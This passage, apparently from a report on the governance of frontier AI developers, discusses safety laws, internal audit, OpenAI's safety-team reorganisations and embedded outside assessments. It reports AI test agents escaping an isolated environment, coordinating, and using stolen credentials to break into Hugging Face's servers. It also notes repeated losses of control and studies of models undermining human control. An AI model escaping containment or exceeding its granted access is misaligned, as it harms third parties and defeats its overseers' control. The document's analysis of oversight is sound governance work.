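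The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Suppose Larkfield promises that no model will go on sale without the safety lead's written approval, and a competitor promises to consider safety advice "as appropriate". If both chief executives ignore an objection, only Larkfield has clearly broken its promise. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to copy the competitor. Customers, staff and outside raters push companies to make firmer promises, but a law that specified a few of the promises would remove most of the advantage of vagueness.

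New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that state legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers designate senior staff to be responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such requirement. The act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents promptly, with fines for violations, and lets them choose their own reporting lines.

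The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of the structure but has no legal force. Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Of the five developers, only OpenAI described a board committee with clear responsibility for AI risk in its 2025 framework. If the other four name one in their next frameworks and give it the power to reverse a release, the accord will have had some effect.

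### The case for internal audit

None of these American or European rules gives directors their own staff to find out what is happening inside the company. Schuett, who had adapted the three lines model for AI companies, addressed this in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that developers did not seem to follow established risk management practices. Directors who hear only from executives may not learn about either problem. An audit team that reports to the board could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. Schuett presented this as an obvious first step that might not be enough.

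Gomez and colleagues worked out how a developer could build such a team. The developer would have to decide what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

An audit of the model checks whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold under attack. It gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. It also does not protect against theft of the model. An audit of the surrounding systems checks controls such as access to unreleased models, monitoring and incident response. An audit of governance examines who makes decisions, how concerns reach the board and who can override a safeguard. A governance audit stays valid for longer because governance changes slowly, and it costs less because ordinary audit methods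 work.

The frequency of audits matters because developers release models often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, or about three a year. If Larkfield audited its newest model once a year, two of every three models would reach the market without an audit. Auditing every release would solve that but would take safety engineers away from other work at the busiest time. A yearly governance audit and a shorter check on each important model would be a reasonable compromise.

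Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The internal staff can handle the most sensitive material, while the outsiders add expertise and some independence from the company. Besides policies and organisation charts, auditors need incident records, interviews with staff and, for some questions, test results and access to the computer systems. Each extra person with that access increases the risk of a leak, so Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access, secure rooms and time limits.

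Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone yet audits an AI developer's governance as a whole. Their ratings of cost and delay are informed judgements, and the benefits are untested.

### Models that never go on sale

A company can use a powerful model in its own research months before releasing it to customers. A release review may come too late for some risks, such as an employee misusing the model or the model tampering with the company's systems. Gomez and colleagues note that outside checks mostly don't cover this period.

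*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes two bodies to govern how AI companies use their own models internally. A technical team would apply the rules day to day, and an oversight board would supervise the team. At Larkfield, the team might decide which researchers can use a new model and which systems the model can access, and watch for unexpected behaviour. The board would rule on requests to give the model much more freedom, such as letting it run experiments overnight without supervision.

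This differs from Anthropic's policy mainly in timing. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, at least where those risks come from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Its next risk report must also discuss how it decided to use such models internally. In both cases Anthropic explains itself after the model is in use, although the Responsible Scaling Officer may have had to approve the decision earlier. OpenAI applies its companion framework to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

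If a separate board for internal model use had to meet about every change of access, researchers would look for ways around it, because they use new models constantly. The technical team would have to settle most requests itself and refer only a few to the board. This would give the team much of the real authority, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts when a superior is overloaded, so the team's reporting line would matter at least as much as the board's membership.

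### One release decision, step by step

Larkfield wants to sell a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its framework allows the sale only if the safeguards block at least 98 per cent of test attempts to misuse the model for hacking.

The product team, in the first line, owns the risk and runs 200 attempts to get past the safeguards. Three succeed, so the safeguards block 98.5 per cent and the model passes. The safety team, in the second line, repeats the test with 200 attempts of its own design. Eleven succeed, which lowers the share blocked across all 400 attempts to 96.5 per cent. The head of product says that no real customer would try such strange attacks. The safety lead replies that criminals would try them, and refuses to sign.

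Under Larkfield's rules, the dispute goes to the chief executive, who postpones the launch by ten days. Engineers repair the weakness, both teams test again, and four of 400 attempts succeed. The model goes on sale with a written record of the objection, the repair and the new result.

Six months later an internal auditor, in the third line, examines 12 of the company's releases, including this one. She finds that this release followed the rules, but in three others the safety team received the model after the sales staff had announced a launch date, and in one, somebody had cut a two-page objection to a single sentence before it reached the directors. She reports this to the board without needing the chief executive's permission.

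At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would both have to approve such a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation, the leadership could reject it, and the board committee could reverse the leadership's decision. Neither company has published a clear equivalent of the auditor's visit. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. OpenAI promises regular legal and compliance reviews. It also assesses its companion framework every year, but the legal department, which oversees changes to that framework, helps decide what the assessment considers.

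When the directors get involved also matters, because reversing a decision before launch prevents the harm. If the board acts two weeks after launch, customers have already used the model, and the developer can't recall the copies if it has published the model for anyone to download.

### Cost, scarce expertise and box-ticking

An AI developer is likely to mind the staff time that audits take more than the auditors' salaries. Ten safety staff at Larkfield together work about 2,500 days a year. If an audit takes five days from each of four people, quarterly audits use 80 days a year, or about 3 per cent of the team's time. The team can spare that time unless all the audits fall just before a release, and the board can schedule audits of governance and security for quieter months. A start-up with two safety staff would have a better reason to object, but it could share outside auditors or begin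 with one review a year.

Expertise is harder to find. Few people can tell whether a test for dangerous abilities is misleading, and most of them already design such tests for developers or for the organisations that evaluate them. Hiring them as auditors may take them away from safety work. A company can start with checks on access controls and decision records, which mostly need ordinary audit skills. But that answers only part of the objection, because the people who built and tested a model would still make the hardest judgements, which are about what it can do.

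Outside specialists could fill some of the gap. For its public risk reports, Anthropic wants reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and whose organisations do not depend entirely on continued work for it and similar developers. These conditions are sensible, but they exclude some of the most knowledgeable people.

The most serious of these objections is that an audit can become box-ticking, which uses up money and expertise without finding anything useful. Meyer and Rowan would expect this from an organisation that wants to look responsible. The risk is particularly high when a review covers only procedure, because executives can follow every step and still approve something dangerous.

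Auditors can ask questions that managers can't answer with a signed form, such as how often the company released a model that had failed one of the company's own tests, how often a safety objection moved a launch date, and how long temporary exceptions have lasted. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA had left many of its waivers for critical shuttle parts unreviewed for long periods. An auditor would have seen this by checking the dates, but would probably have been satisfied with the waivers after checking only for signatures.

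## Reorganisations and incidents at AI developers

A safety framework can name an adviser and a decision maker, but the adviser's team may have a new manager or no longer exist by the next release. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff since 2023, and leaked memos, resignations and its own announcements make these changes easier to follow than those at any other AI developer.

| Team | Mandate | Senior backer | Reporting line | Tie to product work |
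|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–2024 | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist | Sutskever led it jointly | Long-term research, with little part in launches |
| Preparedness, from 2023 | Tracking and preparing for catastrophic risks | The chief technology officer, at first | To the chief technology officer, at first | Tested new models for dangerous abilities |
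| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AI that matches people at most work | Unclear | Unclear | Advice, mainly on policy |
| Mission Alignment, 2024–2026 | Keeping the company's work true to its stated mission | Sam Altman, chief executive | To Altman | Worked across the company without a required sign-off |
| All safety teams, from July 2026 | Safety of models and products | Mark Chen, chief research officer | Through the head of safety to a vice-president of research and safety | Meant to influence models, products and launches earlier |

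### The first four teams

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year deadline and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, so it had a senior advocate who also worked on it. That November he reportedly played a key part in the board's attempt to remove Altman, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, and then supported Altman's return. He also lost his own board seat. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed a member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information.

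OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the same month both its leaders left. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* attributes their resignations to that decision, although both men had announced their departures a few days before the decision became public. Leike complained that his team had not received the promised computing power and that the company cared more about launching products than about safety.

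Altman later described the 20 per cent as a commitment to safety work generally, but TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* points out that the original promise was to Superalignment. That promise covered a fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023, which is only a twentieth of the total once the company has four times as much. A safety team negotiating a budget would benefit from settling which total the percentage refers to and how the company will show that it has provided the computing power.

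In their public reply to the departures, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for tight feedback and "harmony of safety and capabilities", as quoted in Futurism's *Sam Altman Clearly Freaked Out by Reaction to News*. They did not propose a separate safety organisation. Two years later, Chen gave a similar reason for the reorganisation.

Preparedness had the more immediate task of assessing the models OpenAI was developing. In an early job advertisement, OpenAI said the team reported directly to the chief technology officer and would connect tests of what models could do with attempts to make them misbehave. Less than a year after creating the team, OpenAI moved its head, Aleksander Madry, to research on AI reasoning, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αναζητά νέο Επικεφαλής Ετοιμότητας*, which cites a TechCrunch report. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left the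 company in September 2024. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of Preparedness to put the company's framework into practice.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI spread his team's members across the company and passed some of their projects to Mission Alignment, a team it had created a month earlier. Joshua Achiam led Mission Alignment and reported to Altman. In early 2026 OpenAI gave the team's six or seven members other jobs and made Achiam its chief futurist.

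Mission Alignment had a direct line to the chief executive and lasted less than a year and a half. Superalignment, which the chief scientist co-led, lasted ten months. Preparedness started lower in the organisation and lost both its first head and the executive it reported to. Its work continued, probably because OpenAI had promised to test each major model before release. A safety team may be better protected by a task that every launch depends on than by a prominent backer. The evidence for this is limited to four teams at one company, and the tests could continue even if the people running them lost influence.

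### Safety and research under one vice-president

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Wired reported the change from an internal memo, and Stan (2026) summarised it in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

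According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen told Wired that safety work had to be part of developing the most advanced models, so that it could influence models, products and launches earlier and more directly. The interviews with AI ethics staff lend his reason some support, since those staff often received a product too late to change it.

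Critics worried that the safety teams would lose their independence. If a test suggests that a promising model is dangerous, somebody has to choose between research progress and caution, and Glaese was now responsible for both. With separate reporting lines, the two sides would have to take their dispute to a more senior executive, whereas a single vice-president can settle it before anyone above her hears about it. NASA and Boeing both moved towards separate reporting lines after their accidents.

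The change at OpenAI could still be worthwhile. In the earlier figures for a separate office, the share of hazards noticed was 0.3 and the share of those acted on was 0.9. If joining the research organisation doubles the share noticed to 0.6, the share acted on can fall to 0.45 before the company is worse off. Chen's argument is about the share noticed and the critics' is about the share acted on, so both could be right. Outsiders could tell which effect was larger only if OpenAI published how often safety staff objected and what happened next.

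An objection could also go outside the reporting line, to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee, which still had their roles under the Preparedness Framework. But both bodies depend on what safety staff tell them, and Glaese's organisation now had a say in the careers of those staff.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) relayed the story in *OpenAI preparedness team* on 17 August. The next day she added OpenAI's denial and admitted that she should have asked the company for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

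OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that can improve itself all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called the head of safety. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff inside existing teams were taking responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In both accounts, the work continued and OpenAI had divided it among specialists, but the accounts differ on whether a separate Preparedness team still existed.

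The disagreement matters more because it is unclear who compares the specialists' findings. Constantin concluded from the original report that no single team had the whole picture any more. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it, but she also manages the rest of the company's safety work. The statement to Constantin did not mention the head of Preparedness OpenAI had hired earlier in the year, who still held the post when Engadget covered the July reorganisation.

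Specialists working separately can miss dangers that span their fields. A cybersecurity lead might find that a model is good at breaking into computers, while an alignment researcher finds that it ignores limits on its task. Each finding could look manageable alone, and neither specialist is required to consider them together. The space shuttle programme had the same gap before the Columbia accident. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by saying who writes the combined assessment of a model and how much time that person spends on it.

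### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, got out and reached the internet. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

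According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents and more isolated places to test them. These are mostly technical remedies. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) looks more closely at the human decisions. OpenAI's employees had to choose how to test a model whose abilities they did not know, how to supervise it, what to do when they discovered agents coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume.

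Each of those choices depends on stop authority or on information reaching the right person. Public accounts describe the agents' actions in great detail but do not establish who made the choices or whether any safety engineer objected. The Columbia investigators had records of what engineers asked for and how managers answered. Without comparable evidence from OpenAI, outsiders cannot tell whether the safety staff were in the wrong part of the organisation, lacked authority, or agreed with a plan that turned out badly.

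The order of events has encouraged people to connect the attack with the reorganisation.

| Date in 2026 | Organisation and staff | Incidents and pauses |
|---|---|---|
| June | Heidecke still runs safety systems | Models access non-public Australian government data, according to California |
| 10 July | Wired reports that safety teams will move under Glaese | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents attack Hugging Face |
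| End of July | Senior specialists take over Preparedness work | |
| August and September | Robinson resigns | OpenAI pauses some training and cancels a model's release |
| 1 October | OpenAI confirms that it has dismissed three researchers | |

According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, starting the day after the news of the reorganisation. A new reporting line is unlikely to have weakened a test environment within a day. The alleged Australian incident came even earlier. The change to Preparedness came after the attack, so it cannot have caused it but might have been a response to it. The Financial Times offered another explanation, that OpenAI was simplifying its structure before selling shares to the public.

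The reorganisation and the attack could also have a common cause. A company under commercial pressure might merge teams to speed up decisions and, separately, supervise its tests less closely. The two events could then happen close together even if the reorganisation had no effect on the attack. In that case, the company would need to reduce the pressure, and moving the safety team back would do little.

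Coincidence becomes more likely as incidents become more frequent. Suppose Larkfield has 24 incidents at random times in a year and reorganises its safety team once. The chance that at least one incident occurs in the following 30 days is

1 − (335/365)²⁴ ≈ 0.87

If Larkfield had only two incidents a year, the probability of the same coincidence would be about 16 per cent. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so almost any change to its structure would have come within a short time of an incident.

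The later pauses are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped parts of its training more than once in August and September, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety staff may have gained influence by working closely with researchers, as Chen intended. But after an attack on another company, with regulators watching, executives might have ordered the pauses wherever safety staff sat in the organisation. It would help to know who proposed each pause and how long the proposal took to reach someone who could approve it.

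### Robinson's essay and California's lawsuit

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) places him in the Safety Systems team. In late September he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, which Asianet Newsable summarised. Robinson wrote that the company's "culture is broken". He said it habitually released systems, found out what went wrong and then improved the safeguards. He thought this guaranteed periodic failures and that AI was becoming too powerful for the company to keep learning this way.

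His criticism deserves some weight because he had watched the same process through a dozen releases. He also had less reason than a current employee to protect the company, although people who resign are more likely than those who stay to think things are going badly. He wanted AI laboratories to be run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. This is largely separate from the question of who manages the safety team, because a layer of protection can fail under any reporting line if everyone works in what he called "perpetual sprints".

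On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, allowed agents into other organisations' systems and created a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports an allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before the attack.

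OpenAI replied that it had worked extensively and openly on the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major developer had found. No court has ruled on the claims. The figure of more than 80 losses of control is better supported than the allegation about culture, because it comes from OpenAI's own disclosures to the state. However, IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

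California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court may count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. Even if the state loses, the case might reveal who knew about the escape and who could have stopped the test, because lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath.

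### Three dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which follows the Wall Street Journal's story, Korbak worked on safety and the other two on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the misconduct included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*).

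Korbak gave his version in a post on X on 8 October, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and he learned that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

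OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note the next day. They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company did not say what the further breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the note in full.

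Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the dismissals would look much the same either way. All three researchers had publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI development. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had been among the more vocal people at OpenAI about how hard the Astra model was to monitor. That fits the researchers' belief that the company wanted to get rid of critics. But a critic can also break a rule on confidential information, and a company has good reason to enforce such rules when outsiders might steal its models.

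They do expose a weakness in using one employee as the link to an outside evaluator. The evaluator wants as much information as possible, while the company wants to control what it discloses. Without written rules on what the contact may share, that person can do the job well and still be accused later of sharing too much. Larkfield could give its contact a list of approved material and name someone to answer unclear requests within a day. It could also require a board committee to review the evidence before the contact is dismissed. OpenAI could still ask its own Safety and Security Committee for such a review and publish the conclusion without the confidential details.

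OpenAI's other staff will draw their own conclusions from the firings, whatever the evidence shows. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports the researchers' fear that OpenAI's statements about them had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Boeing's staff similarly worried about retaliation after their reporting lines changed. A survey of OpenAI's safety teams before and after October would be better evidence than either side's prediction, if someone other than the teams' managers collected the answers.

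### Outside assessors inside the building

METR's investigation of the attack was the first serious attempt to put outsiders among OpenAI's staff. Two people from METR and one from another non-profit spent six days in the company's offices, at most 18 working days in total, investigating an incident that involved hundreds of agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

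On 12 September Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar promise. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for the work, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The principles centre on a safety case, a structured argument for why the company is managing the risks of an activity well enough. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports that argument and whether OpenAI's teams had kept to the conditions in it. OpenAI would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

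The first agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the other parties. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team of the four with published staff numbers. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, about 500 working days in total. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. It can choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges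 that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

Assessors' contact with staff is much more restricted than an employee's would be. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. Assessors can ask to add people to the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the same report that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

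Apollo also cannot publish something it learned in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm a point. thezvi quotes these terms and observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The September principles had included a very similar question.

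Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each team member and decides every request for more access, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies computers and office space. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the public version cannot include results about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

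OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This gives directors a source of information that does not depend on what executives decide to report. The published terms give Transluce no power to delay a release, so the committee would have to act on the findings itself.

Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This partly answers the complaint that second-line staff may not know what they aren't being shown, but the list will cover only what the assessors know to ask about. A casual remark from an unapproved engineer might be the only clue to a test that went wrong, and the terms make such a remark less likely.

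Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may be very useful, but it is more like the support a second-line team gives developers than an independent check. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

OpenAI told NPR that no standard exists yet for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027. Korbak considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise, and the published terms do fall short of it. The pilots still give outsiders far more time inside the company than METR had in the summer. The terms of next year's agreements should make it easier to judge whether the pilots are a first step or all that OpenAI will offer.

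### Anthropic and the larger companies

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, a more visible change than any it has made to its reporting lines. A developer that does this accepts slower product work, which is stronger evidence of commitment than a statement from the chief executive. The engineers also know the systems they have to repair. Such a transfer gives them the time and means to respond, which Punjab's education officials may have lacked.

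Adding people to a safety team does not give it more authority. The transfer of engineers did not increase the power of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Security and reliability work can prevent a model from escaping, or limit the damage if it does, without affecting who decides whether a dangerous model goes on sale. The transfer's effect would also depend on whether the engineers' new managers set their priorities for years or lent them back before the next launch.

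Anthropic has also had incidents and departures, including that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. He resigned in September, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised to let outside evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. If the agreements match that promise, they will include a check that OpenAI's pilots leave out. In April 2024 Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building models, a reason very similar to Chen's. It put other teams under a central trust and safety group. As with OpenAI, the public record does not show whether safety staff changed more decisions afterwards.

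In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company-wide rules on responsible AI. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven when it closed. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets those rules. A company can therefore keep its written rules and the office responsible for them while losing the people who connected them to daily work. Microsoft also had responsible AI staff elsewhere, so the closure does not show that it had abandoned the subject.

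Meta split up its responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. This brought them closer to product development but removed a central team that could compare products. In 2025, Meta also planned to automate most of its product risk reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Automation can relieve a small team of routine checks, but it depends heavily on product staff accurately describing the risks of their own products.

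These companies combined central and embedded staff in different ways, and several of them had incidents. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations at Irregular, an outside testing firm, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the same supplier's errors affected all three developers despite their different structures. Each developer could have caught the errors by checking the supplier's test environment before the agents started work, whoever the checker reported to.

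### What uneven disclosure does to the comparison

OpenAI appears in this record more often than its rivals, partly because more of its staff have spoken publicly and it has published more about the Hugging Face attack. Its incident figures also depend on what is counted. It reported more than 80 losses of control to California, and it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access connected to its systems, although some of these notices did not involve confidential data. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them, including failed attempts to get round a safeguard.

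Suppose one developer has 100 serious incidents and detects and discloses 80 of them, while another has 200 and discloses 40. The second would look safer despite having twice as many incidents. Better monitoring would make its published record look worse at first. OpenAI says it now detects misbehaviour faster and shares more about it, so a rise in its reported incidents next year could be a sign of improvement.

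The same bias affects reorganisations. A company whose staff leak memos will seem to change its safety teams more often than one that makes the same changes quietly. Google DeepMind's safety staff may have gained or lost as much influence as OpenAI's without journalists finding out. Comparisons would be fairer if developers used a common definition of an incident and reported every change in who manages their safety staff and how many releases those staff had delayed.
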